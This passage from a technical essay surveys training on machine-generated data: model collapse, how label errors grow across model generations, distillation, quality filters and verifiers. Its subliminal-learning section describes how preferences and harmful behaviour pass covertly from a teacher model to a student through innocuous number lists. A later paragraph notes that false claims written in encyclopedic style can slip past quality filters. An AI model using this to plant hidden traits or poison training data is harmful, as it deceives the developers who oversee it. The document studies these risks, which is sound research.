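These are machine labels too, and Pew Research Center's methodology gives some idea of their accuracy. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which must be false alarms. If it still wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches, say, 90% of AI pages, the true share is (10 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 10.1%, so false alarms and misses would roughly cancel. But nobody has established the 90%. A commercial detector agreed with Open Pangram on 96% of pages, but the same company makes both, and high agreement is easy when most pages are plainly human. The 35% is less reliable than the 10%, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and those are not a random selection. It matches a separate study by Dolezal and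 colleagues, who found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites.

On these figures, training on the web is much closer to accumulation than to full replacement. About 90% of the pages showed no significant signs of AI authorship, and old snapshots remain available, so developers can keep using text from before 2022. The web also has one advantage over Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, since people keep adding new text of their own. Replacement may still describe other parts of a developer's work, such as a small specialised model repeatedly retrained on its own latest answers.

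The share of AI text among new pages has been rising, but it is also still below the one half at which Amin and colleagues' standard learner slows down. Their theory leaves out systematic errors, which may make the web worse than their model. If all AI-written pages shared a fixed bias, Dohmatob and colleagues' formula would put the error floor at 1% of the error from training on synthetic data alone for a 10% share, and about 12% for a 35% share. A fixed bias is doubtful, because newer models write better text, people choose which outputs to publish, and developers filter what they collect, although a filter helps only if it can recognise the errors. An edited page may also contain much human work.

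Page counts are only a rough guide to training data. A long page contributes more text than a short one, Common Crawl misses much paywalled text, and developers deliberately add large amounts of synthetic text.

Catastrophic model collapse therefore looks unlikely for models trained on the web, and the steady improvement of models since 2022 also counts against it. The loss of rare cases is still an open problem, because it would hardly change average scores. This loss appeared in the face experiment even though the researchers had kept all the real photographs.

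### An experiment that would decide it

Existing experiments either run at a realistic size for only one round or run for many rounds with very small models. A better test would train several generations of moderately large models from scratch on a growing collection of text. Each round would add both new human text and generated text, with generated text making up, for example, 10%, 35% or 70% of the new material. A parallel series would get the same total amount of text, all of it human, to separate the effect of generated text from the effect of more text.

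The tests would have to sort facts by how often they appeared in the original collection, and people would have to check the answers against sources outside it. If average error levelled off and rare facts survived, Schaeffer and colleagues' optimism would be justified and their remaining worry would be smaller. If the human-only series kept improving with more data while the mixed series stalled, that would support Dohmatob and colleagues. If average error stayed flat while the models steadily lost rarely mentioned facts, that would confirm the danger both groups take seriously. Each series would need several runs, since the bell curve shows how far a typical run can differ from the average of many.

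A cheaper study could examine the assumption on which the two theories differ most by giving the same factual questions to successive generations of models from different developers and comparing their wrong answers. Mistakes that differ from model to model would tend to cancel out in a large collection of generated text, but adding more text would only repeat the mistakes that models share.

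## Whether label errors grow as models train on each other's labels

In the loops discussed here, the inputs are usually real photographs, scans or messages and only the labels come from a model, whereas model collapse concerns generated text and images. Label errors grow if each new model adds mistakes faster than it corrects the ones it inherits. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong at the start and each generation gets 2% of the previously correct cases wrong. If each generation also corrects 10% of the wrong labels, the error rate reaches 10.5% after five generations and levels off at 2/(2 + 10), or about 17%. If it corrects 40% instead, the error rate settles just under 5%. The toy protein database had no corrections, which is why its share of wrong labels kept rising.

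### How a student learns from a teacher

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer and then converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write the conversion as

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the logit for answer i and T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. The full set of probabilities is a soft label. A hard label gives only one answer.

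To learn from a soft label p, the student adjusts its own probabilities q to reduce the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is lowest when q equals p. If some correct labels are available as well, Hinton and colleagues combine two terms:

loss = w × T² × (cross-entropy with the teacher's soft labels at temperature T) + (1 − w) × (cross-entropy with the correct labels at temperature 1).

The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. The best results came when the correct labels had a much smaller weight than the teacher's outputs. Without correct labels, the second term disappears, and nothing in the loss pulls the student away from the teacher's mistakes.

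Soft labels are useful because they show which wrong answers are nearly right. A teacher may give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and reverse those odds for another 2. In Hinton and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146, but the small one made 74 when it also learned to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20.

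They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they adjusted the student's overall tendency to answer "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had contained enough information about what a 3 looks like for the student to recognise one.

### What a hard label leaves out

Suppose 100 scans look identical to the teacher, and it gives each a 70% chance of showing a disease. With soft labels, the student's loss on each scan is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), where q is the student's predicted probability of disease. This loss is lowest at q = 0.7. If the developer keeps only the more likely answer, all 100 scans are labelled "diseased". The loss is then −log q, which keeps falling until q = 1, so training pushes the student towards certainty. This fits the definition of label laundering, because the file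 no longer records the 70% even though there is no new evidence about the scans.

The developer could instead draw each hard label at random according to the teacher's probabilities. This would label about 70 scans diseased and 30 healthy, so the student would again learn 70%.

If the teacher's 70% is accurate, always choosing the likelier answer labels 70 of 100 scans correctly, while sampling labels about 58 correctly (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). A developer who compares the two label files only by accuracy will therefore choose the one that has lost the teacher's uncertainty. Neither sampling nor soft labels can correct the teacher's probability if it is wrong. If only 40 of the scans show the disease, the student will still learn 70%.

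### When a feedback loop stays stable

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies what happens when a model's labels become part of its successor's training data. It mentions that Google researchers began watermarking machine translations because they worried their translation model would train on its own output from the web.

In their example, a dataset of female healthcare workers contains twice as many nurses as doctors, and nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two. A model that always picks the more likely label will call every new person a nurse. If people label half of the new photographs and the model labels the other half, the share of nurses in the dataset rises from 67% towards 83%. If the model labels 80% of them, the share rises towards 93%. If the model instead samples each label according to its predicted probability, the share stays at 67%.

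They proved a limit on such drift. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k, and the next model trains on everything collected so far. Let δ be the most that a single round of training can shift the proportion of interest, such as the share of nurses, away from its value in the training data. The total shift then never exceeds

δ × (m + k)/m,

however many rounds follow. A short calculation shows where this comes from. In the long run, a share r = k/(m + k) of the data has machine labels. If the model is off by b, the whole dataset is off by rb, and training adds at most δ. So b is at most rb + δ, which rearranges to δ/(1 − r), the same expression. With half the new labels from the model, the limit is 2δ, and with 80% it is 5δ.

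Their experiments show why δ matters. In the first, half of the synthetic images showed dogs. After 90 rounds with 80% machine labels, the share of images the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The classifier roughly reproduced the proportions in its training data, even though it did not explicitly sample its labels. Its accuracy improved by 1.6 points as the dataset grew, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the drift.

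The second experiment used photographs of activities, such as cooking, in which women were the majority. About 70% of the people in these photographs were labeled "female", but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% with 80% machine labels and 95% with 50%. The formula's upper limit for the 80% case was 70 + 5 × 20, or 170%, so it ruled nothing out. Of the 27-point rise in that case, 20 points came from training the first model, before any of its labels had entered the data. For activities in which men were the majority, predictions shifted toward "male".

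In the third experiment, a small language model completed sentences. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it used beam search. The beam search increase was more than the formula allowed. Taori and Hashimoto think this happened because a language model isn't guaranteed to reproduce the proportions in its training data, and searching for the most likely text, as beam search does, makes the problem worse.

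The guarantee covers only the proportion that someone chooses to measure. A model could keep the share of nurses at 67% while mislabeling many doctors as nurses and many nurses as doctors.

### Repeated refitting

Training on a model's own labels can also remove errors for a while. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026), a linear model first learns from noisy labels, and each later model learns from its predecessor's exact predictions on a fresh batch of inputs. Each batch has fewer examples than variables, so the new model recovers only part of what its predecessor learned.

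Some of what disappears is noise and some is real signal. Suppose there are twice as many variables as examples, the noise is as strong as the signal, and the signal lies along one pattern that varies 25 times as much as any other. Each round then halves the squared error left over from the noise but shrinks the real pattern by only about 4%. The paper's formulas give these squared errors, on a scale where a model that always predicts zero scores 1:

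| Refits | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

Six refits make the model far better, but with enough of them it would lose everything it had learned, weaker patterns sooner than strong ones. If there were more examples than variables, each student would copy its teacher exactly, so refitting would neither improve nor degrade the model. The theory assumes random noise in the first labels, so it gives no reason to expect that refitting would remove a systematic error that follows a strong pattern in the data.

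Label errors can do damage before researchers fit the final model. Researchers with thousands of possible variables often screen them first, ranking them by how closely each one tracks the label and keeping only the top few. Zhang and Chen (2026) show in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* that repeated machine labelling can make screening discard variables that matter.

In the simplest case, the variables are unrelated to one another and each labeller has half as many examples as variables. The average signal then halves every generation, so about a thousandth of it is left after ten generations. The true predictors still rank first on average, but their lead is so small that chance differences in the sample obscure it. Eventually the ranking is no better than random. If three of 4,000 variables matter and the researcher keeps the top 100, a random ranking has about a 1 in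 66,000 chance of keeping all three.

The problem can be worse when variables are correlated, because an irrelevant variable may rank above a relevant one. A larger sample then only reinforces the wrong ranking. Even perfect labels in the final step can't restore a discarded variable, although a related one may partly replace it.

Zhang and Chen tested this on a real dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 measurements of gene activity, using three screening methods. Over successive generations, the selected variables overlapped less and less with those that would have been selected using the real labels. Predictions got worse even when the final model trained on real labels. Keeping real labels for half the observations generally helped. Accumulating all the earlier batches gave the lowest error when the final model trained on the labels available in the loop, but it preserved the original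 selection less reliably for one of the three methods. Their theory suggests that accumulation is not a complete remedy because, in the long run, it preserves only what could be learned from the first batch of real labels, so a predictor whose signal was too weak in that batch can remain unselected.

### Small classifiers trained on language models' labels

*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* measured a single generation of this process on text. Two small Qwen2.5 language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, labelled the training texts for four tasks: judging film reviews, sorting products, identifying political positions in manifestos, and separating hate speech from merely offensive language. The researchers then trained a smaller classifier, RoBERTa, on either these labels or the datasets' human labels. They did each training run five times, and "same answer"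 in the table is the share of predictions that did not change across the five runs.

| Task | Accuracy: human / 3B / 7B labels | Same answer: human / 3B / 7B labels |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% / 93.3% / 93.0% | 90% / 90% / 87% |
| Products | 96.3% / 66.1% / 92.7% | 95% / 70% / 69% |
| Manifestos | 83.6% / 66.0% / 71.5% | 82% / 50% / 30% |
| Hate speech | 91.1% / 86.9% / 83.9% | 89% / 47% / 77% |

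Machine labels were nearly as good as human ones for film reviews, but not for the manifestos. There, the larger model's labels led to more accurate but less consistent predictions than the smaller one's. More than two thirds of the predictions changed in at least one of the five runs, which an accuracy figure from one run would not show.

The errors were concentrated in the rarer categories, where both the language model and its student did badly. On the manifestos, a score that gives every category equal weight fell from 79.4 with human labels to 60.6 with the 7B model's labels, a larger drop than in accuracy. Performance also stopped improving earlier as the researchers added machine-labelled examples. They attribute this to the language model's systematic errors, which adding more of its labels cannot reduce.

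The researchers tried two repairs. The first, replacing the 7B model's least confident labels with human ones, did not improve accuracy on the manifestos and lowered it on hate speech, so the model's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes. The second was to label each text several times with different examples in the prompt and use human labels wherever the answers differed. This raised accuracy on the manifestos to 81.6% and the share of unchanged predictions to 82%, about the same as with human labels throughout. The paper concludes that neither repair stabilises training, but its figures for the manifestos contradict that.

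These labellers are weak by current standards, and Philippov and colleagues' word-sense experiment showed that frontier models can produce better training labels than the original human labels. The experiment also stops after one generation, so it shows that student models inherit systematic errors, but not that those errors grow.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire something from its teacher that no individual label contains. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment in four steps:

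1. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 answers.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on these answers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each.

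Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when both training and testing used its standard opening instructions, and in up to 97.9% when both used instructions that called it ChatGPT. The effect varied by animal and was absent for dolphins. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect with computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers, and for harmful behaviour as well as harmless preferences.

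They also proved a theorem that explains how this is possible. A simplified version needs only one small training step. Let teacher and student start with the same weights, θ₀. The teacher takes a step Δ that reduces its loss on some task, such as naming a favourite animal. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on an unrelated input. If J describes how those outputs change when the weights change, the teacher's outputs have moved by about JΔ. A step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

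αJᵀJΔ,

where α is a small positive number. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply this step by Δ:

Δᵀ(αJᵀJΔ) = α‖JΔ‖².

A square can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, not at all. The teacher's step is meant to reduce its loss, so to a first approximation the student's step reduces that loss too, even though the student never trained on the task. If the two models start with different weights, J differs between them and the expression is no longer a square, so this result is no longer guaranteed.

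The theorem covers only the student's first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the teacher's later movement makes the teacher's outputs easier to distinguish from the starting model's, but can also make less of the change recoverable over many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked what happens over a full training run. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using ten of its outputs, and had three spare outputs that played no part in the task. A student with the same starting weights learned to match only the spare outputs, on images of random noise.

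The student then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its training steps were almost unrelated to the digit task, with an average alignment of 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, but the small gains added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still matched the spare outputs just as well.

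Later studies disagree about how general the effect is in language models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that instructing a model to love an animal has much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to its internal activity, and that the student model learns a similar vector. Since models represent concepts differently, a vector related to wolves in one model may be meaningless in another. This would explain why Cloud and colleagues did not find transfer between models with different starting weights.

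In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that preferences can transfer between different models, though usually much more weakly than between copies of the same model. They trained many small students under different settings and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every comparison model. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were copies of the same model, with a median gain of 35 percentage points in those runs. It happened in 19% of runs when the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer was more reliable with soft labels, and a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Using a different base model for the student therefore reduces the risk of transfer but does not remove it.

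Studies also disagree about which training methods produce the effect. Nief and colleagues saw it only when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on, and not when they trained all the model's weights. It was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size. Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters. Nief and colleagues also found that their model's preference for wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they removed its standard opening instructions at test time, so a test under the wrong conditions could easily miss the effect.

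Testing a student model for the wrong trait could also miss what it picked up from its teacher. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did in 678 of 900 cases. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to look for such changes without knowing the teacher's trait, by comparing the student's add-on weights with directions that represent words in the base model.

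Checking labels one at a time may not be enough, because every number in the wolf experiment was an acceptable answer to the request. A developer with a record of which model wrote the numbers, and under what instructions, would at least know there was something to test for. These experiments cover one teacher and one student, so they do not show that a trait gets stronger along a chain of models.

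### When predictions change the records

In medicine, a feedback loop can form even if nobody stores a machine label, because doctors act on predictions. Suppose a hospital model flags 1,000 similar patients as at risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Without early treatment, 400 of them would develop it. The alerts lead doctors to treat all 1,000 early, and only 100 develop sepsis.

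The hospital then trains a new model on these records. The new model estimates the risk for such patients at 10%, which is below the hospital's alert threshold of 20%, so the alerts stop. Doctors no longer treat these patients early, and 400 of the next 1,000 develop sepsis. A third model trained on those records would estimate the risk at 40%, and the alerts would resume.

Every outcome in the records is correct, so checking the labels would find nothing wrong. The records don't show which patients triggered an alert or what the doctors did about it. The error in this example swings back and forth instead of growing steadily, so a study of only two generations could be misleading.

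### What would settle the growth rate

Measuring the two rates in the opening example, new mistakes and corrections, would show how fast errors grow in practice, but none of these experiments tracks both through several generations of language models. A direct test would start with a large collection of real texts or scans. One model would label a small part of it, a second model would train on those labels and label the next part, and the process would continue for perhaps ten rounds. Separate chains of models would use hard, sampled and soft labels, and some would add gold labels for 5% or 20% of each batch. Half the chains would keep the same base model throughout, and the others would switch to a stronger one each round, as developers usually do.

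Every model would also label a fixed set of gold-labeled cases that none of them had trained on. The researchers could then see which mistakes each model had inherited, corrected or introduced, and whether the mistakes clustered in rare categories. If stronger models corrected most inherited errors, unchecked labels would do little lasting harm. If they corrected the random errors but kept the systematic ones, average accuracy could rise while the same groups of cases stayed mislabeled.

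Companies could measure this on their own systems by giving each new labeller the same 2,000 randomly chosen cases. If the old labeller had 5% of them wrong, there would be about 100 errors to track. A measured correction rate of 10% would then have a margin of error of about six percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from the 40% that kept the error rate steady in the opening example.

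## Whether passing a filter counts as validation

Developers rarely train a model directly on another model's labels or text. They filter the material first, and whatever passes tends to look more trustworthy. But passing is evidence that an item is good only if good items pass more often than bad ones. If both pass at the same rate, the filter makes the dataset smaller but no more accurate. The people who rely on the filter also need to mean the same thing by "good" as the people who built it, which is often not the case with large web filters.

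### How FineWeb-Edu's filter learned to score

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they built the filter that passed the Croatian travel page:

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 randomly chosen web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding up the score criterion by criterion.
2. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict these scores, using 410,000 of the pages.
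3. They tested it on the other 50,000 pages, "treating Llama 3 annotations as ground-truth".
4. They ran it on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored at least 3 after rounding, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

The classifier had an F1 score of 82% on the test pages. F1 combines precision, the share of the pages the classifier kept that Llama 3 would also have kept, and recall, the share of the pages Llama 3 would have kept that the classifier found. If precision and recall were equal, Llama 3 would have rejected 18% of the pages the classifier kept. The score only measures how closely the classifier matches Llama 3, though the paper takes it as a sign that the classifier is good at recognising high-quality educational content. If Llama 3 overrated some kind of page, a classifier that copied the mistake would have scored higher than one that didn't.

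The training experiments are better evidence. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. People wrote these questions, so the tests measure the gain independently of Llama 3's ratings. The researchers chose the cutoff of 3 partly by its results on such tests, but that is unlikely to explain the 11-point gain on ARC.

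The gain is for the collection as a whole, however, and doesn't show that any particular page is good, since the page that predicts a baby's sex from a "Chinese pregnancy calendar" also passed. The filter also had drawbacks that these tests don't measure. It removed a disproportionate share of pages about business, entertainment and travel, and the model trained on unfiltered FineWeb was generally better at predicting Reddit posts and ordinary web text.

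### Three standards of quality

Two other large datasets, DCLM and Nemotron-CC, used different standards:

| Dataset | What its builders took as quality | How they used the scores |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama 3's scores for educational value | Kept pages scoring 3 or more |
| DCLM | Machine-written answers to instructions, and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations | Kept the top 10% |
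| Nemotron-CC | Two other models' scores for educational value, plus DCLM's classifier | Took each page's highest ranking and sorted pages into five levels |

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built DCLM's filter by training a simple word-based classifier to tell about 200,000 examples of good text from as many random web pages. They tried several sets of examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each resulting selection. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model scored 41.0 when the examples of good text were machine-written answers and Reddit posts, and 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia. In a smaller comparison, asking a language model directly whether each page was helpful also did worse than the word-based classifier. The paper also reports that human judgements of quality were of little use for finding good training data. So evidence that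 a page helps a model pass tests is weak evidence that a careful reader would call it good, and vice versa.

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on one snapshot of the web. Together, they rated 11.4 million pages as high quality, but they agreed on only 10.1% of these. DCLM's classifier passed 22% of the pages that FineWeb-Edu's had chosen. Yet models trained on the two selections scored almost the same, averaging 59.0% and 58.4% across nine tests. If filters that choose such different pages can produce about equally good models, failing one of them is weak evidence that a page is poor.

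Su and colleagues warn that a classifier's quality labels don't necessarily match a page's value for training, and they tested the labels. They divided pages into 20 buckets by score, then continued training a partly trained model with each bucket in turn as about a third of the mixture. They named the final five levels according to the average results on nine tests, and six neighbouring buckets fell into the "medium" level. The experiment provided evidence beyond the classifiers' scores, but only about buckets of pages, not individual pages.

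They describe their long-term aim as a flywheel, in which better models produce better quality labels and synthetic text, which then train better models. Such a loop needs outside tests of this kind because, without them, the next model could inherit the previous one's preferences, and the agreement between the two would look like progress.

### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia style

Su and colleagues also had a model rewrite low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia. They did not check whether the rewritten pages were accurate or faithful to the originals. Training on these pages raised the average test score from 52.5% to 54.0% but lowered the MMLU score from 48.2% to 47.1%. They mention misinformation introduced by the rewriting as a possible reason for such drops.

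In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (May 2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz measured how this kind of rewriting affects quality scores. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite them, instructed to keep the information and change only the presentation. Then they scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two that NVIDIA had trained for Nemotron-CC.

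| Classifier | Average score before | Average score after | Pages that went from failing to passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, trained on Mixtral's scores | 1.17 | 1.60 | just over 7% |
| NVIDIA, trained on Nemotron's scores | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu instead of 6%. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. Another test used 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and rewriting raised the average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier in every area. Even at a stricter cutoff of 4, about 1% of the rewritten pages wrongly passed the classifier.

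Some of the increase may be justified, because a page without menus and clutter is easier to learn from. The rewriting model may also have added or dropped information despite its instructions. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train a model on the newly accepted pages, so the experiment doesn't show that those pages do harm. It does show that presentation alone can determine whether a page passes, so someone who wanted to get false claims into training data could improve the odds by making them look like an encyclopedia entry.

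The two researchers then asked whether the problem lay in the classifiers or in Llama 3.1 70B, the language model whose scores they were trained on. Three master's students scored each of 100 pages by the same criteria as the model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower.

The 0.77 figure needs more caution than the others. It is evidence that Llama 3.1 overrates some pages, but it is not an estimate of how much Llama overrates the web. The pages came from those whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, so they were unusually likely to mislead a model. The researchers also spread the sample evenly over Llama's possible scores, which puts Llama's average near 2.5, about twice what the classifiers give an ordinary page. Items picked for high scores tend to get lower ones when scored again. If people agreed with Llama about the average web page, but their scores rose by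 only 0.7 for each point that Llama's rose, the sampling alone would produce a gap of about 0.4.

### A score of 3 depends on the teacher

A classifier trained on a teacher model's scores can inherit that model's tendency to score high or low. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, trained separate classifiers on scores from Gemma, Mistral and Llama. The one trained on Gemma's scores gave the highest scores and the one trained on Llama's the lowest, as their teachers had. The classifiers ranked pages similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.87, but a fixed cutoff of 3 would keep different amounts of text depending on the teacher. Ali and colleagues conclude that such cutoffs have no general validity without extensive testing, and they keep a fixed percentage of the best-ranked pages instead.

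Agreement between three language models could reflect shared biases, so Ali and colleagues compared the models' scores with human scores for 511 pages, each scored by three trained people. On average, the small classifiers' rankings of these pages were slightly closer to the human rankings than those of the language models used to train them. The researchers then kept only pages that all three classifiers ranked highly. The stricter of two cutoffs improved test results in 13 languages by about 7% over a set of hand-written rules, using 16% less text. Passing this filter carries some independent support, because the researchers checked the rankings against human judgements before relying on them.

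The label given to items that pass a filter can also imply more checking than anyone did. For *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025), GPT-4o mini labelled 328,472 lines of web text as either "Clean" or one of 547 kinds of low-quality text that it named itself. Many lines with rare labels looked fine to the researchers, so they changed all the rare labels to "Clean". They did the same with more common labels when most of the lines they sampled looked fine. About a sixth of the lines the model had flagged became "Clean", and a classifier was then trained on the result. The samples were evidence about the groups, but the final "Clean" label doesn't distinguish lines the model accepted from lines it flagged and nobody read.

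### Why filtered text improves test scores

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested whether a filter works by finding pages like its examples of good text. They trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered at different levels of strictness. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on the easier ARC questions. But for most sets of examples, very strict filtering made the models worse at predicting the examples themselves, in some cases worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

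The explanation lies in what a classifier learns when it has to separate good examples from the web. If it sees equal numbers of both, its ideal score for a type of page is

score = share among the examples / (share among the examples + share on the web).

Suppose explanations make up 10% of the examples and 5% of the web, while exam answers make up 1% of the examples and 0.1% of the web. Explanations score 10/15, or 0.67, and exam answers score 1/1.1, or 0.91. The score depends on how much more common a type of text is in the examples than on the web, so a strict filter keeps the exam answers and discards the explanations, even though the examples contain ten times as many explanations.

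This helps because much of the ordinary web is junk, and because the highest-scoring pages tend to resemble the tests. Nait Saada and colleagues got their highest ARC scores when they used ARC questions as the examples. Filtering can even improve on the standard it started from. When they used a large filtered set as the examples for a second, much stricter round, accuracy rose from 50.1% to 53.8%, although nobody had learned anything new about the pages.

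The researchers also proposed a test of whether a score measures quality in a stronger sense. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on it should predict even the dirtier dataset better, because clean data is easier to learn from. This mostly held for data whose documents they had scrambled to varying degrees, but not for data sorted by the filter's scores, which suggests that the scores mainly capture style and subject matter.

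Many developers avoid the problem by defining quality as whatever improves test results. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) does so explicitly for Arabic text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) ranks filters by the test results of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on their output. *MiniCPM4* (2025) extends the idea to the examples used to train a classifier, on the hypothesis that text which improves a model will also teach the classifier to recognise good text. This definition is reasonable for someone building a model, and training runs can check whether text meets it. But a page full of errors also meets it if the page raises the score, so passing a quality filter should not reassure anyone who wants to know whether a page is true.

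### When a pass is evidence that an answer is right

Filters for generated answers have a clearer aim, because many answers are simply right or wrong. Developers often call such a filter a verifier. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right:

| Verifier | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Passes 90% of right and 20% of wrong answers | 630 | 60 | 91% |
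| Passes 90% of both | 630 | 270 | 70% |

A pass from the verifier in the middle row multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The verifier in the bottom row has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answers. It rejects a tenth of them, so it appears to filter them, but a pass leaves the odds unchanged. Marking the 900 answers that passed "verified" and deleting the record of how they were chosen would be label laundering.

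Applying a second verifier to the survivors would raise the share of right answers from 91% to 98% if it had the same rates as the one in the middle row but made its mistakes independently.

An overall pass rate can also hide a verifier's failures on the cases that matter most. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions involve leap years, and the model gets 40 of them wrong. The verifier is also unreliable on leap years and passes 90% of these answers, whether right or wrong. It can still pass 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones overall if it does better on the other questions. Filtering then makes the file much more accurate, but it raises the leap-year share of the errors from 13% (40 of 300) to 60% (36 of 60), so the errors that remain are mostly systematic.

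### The theory of training on verified answers

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good a verifier has to be. In their theory, a simple classifier learns to sort examples into two groups from machine labels, of which a share p are wrong. The verifier keeps a share φ of the correctly labelled examples and a share ψ of the wrongly labelled ones. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if

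(1 − p)φ > pψ, or equivalently p < φ / (φ + ψ).

They prove that, with unlimited data, the classifier trained on the filtered labels makes the best possible decisions whenever p, the share of original labels that are wrong, is below this limit, and learns exactly the wrong answers whenever p is above it. If the verifier passes 90% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones, the limit is 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, so training would succeed even if 80% of the original labels were wrong. If it passes 90% of both, the limit is 50%, the same as with no verifier.

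In theory, the verifier doesn't need to remove every error, because the remaining ones average out, as random label errors do. But errors concentrated in one kind of case, such as leap years, won't average out there. The theory also predicts that the student will jump from total failure to perfection, which a real student with limited data won't do.

Rad and colleagues' later theory of verifiers in reinforcement learning uses the same two rates. Their quantity J equals φ − ψ, so it is 0.7 for the useful verifier and zero for the one with shared blind spots. Feng and colleagues' student can still succeed when J is zero if most labels were right to begin with. In Rad and colleagues' setting, the model learns only from the verifier's rewards, so a verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate doesn't steer it toward right ones.

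Feng and colleagues also ran experiments in which they trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. Eigenvalues are a standard set of numbers that describe a matrix. The model's first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of problems. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was that close for 60.4% of problems, but the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time. The model often produced a right answer without ranking it first, so an outside check could have tripled its accuracy.

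They then tried verifiers on news summaries written by Llama 2. Training on unfiltered summaries produced models worse than the original, while training on well-selected summaries produced better ones, even with an imperfect verifier. Llama 3 is the stronger model, but the results were worse when it selected the summaries than when Llama 2 selected its own. General ability is therefore a poor guide to which model should do the checking. In their theory, the outcome depends on how often the verifier passes that particular generator's right and wrong outputs.

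### Checks that reach outside the model

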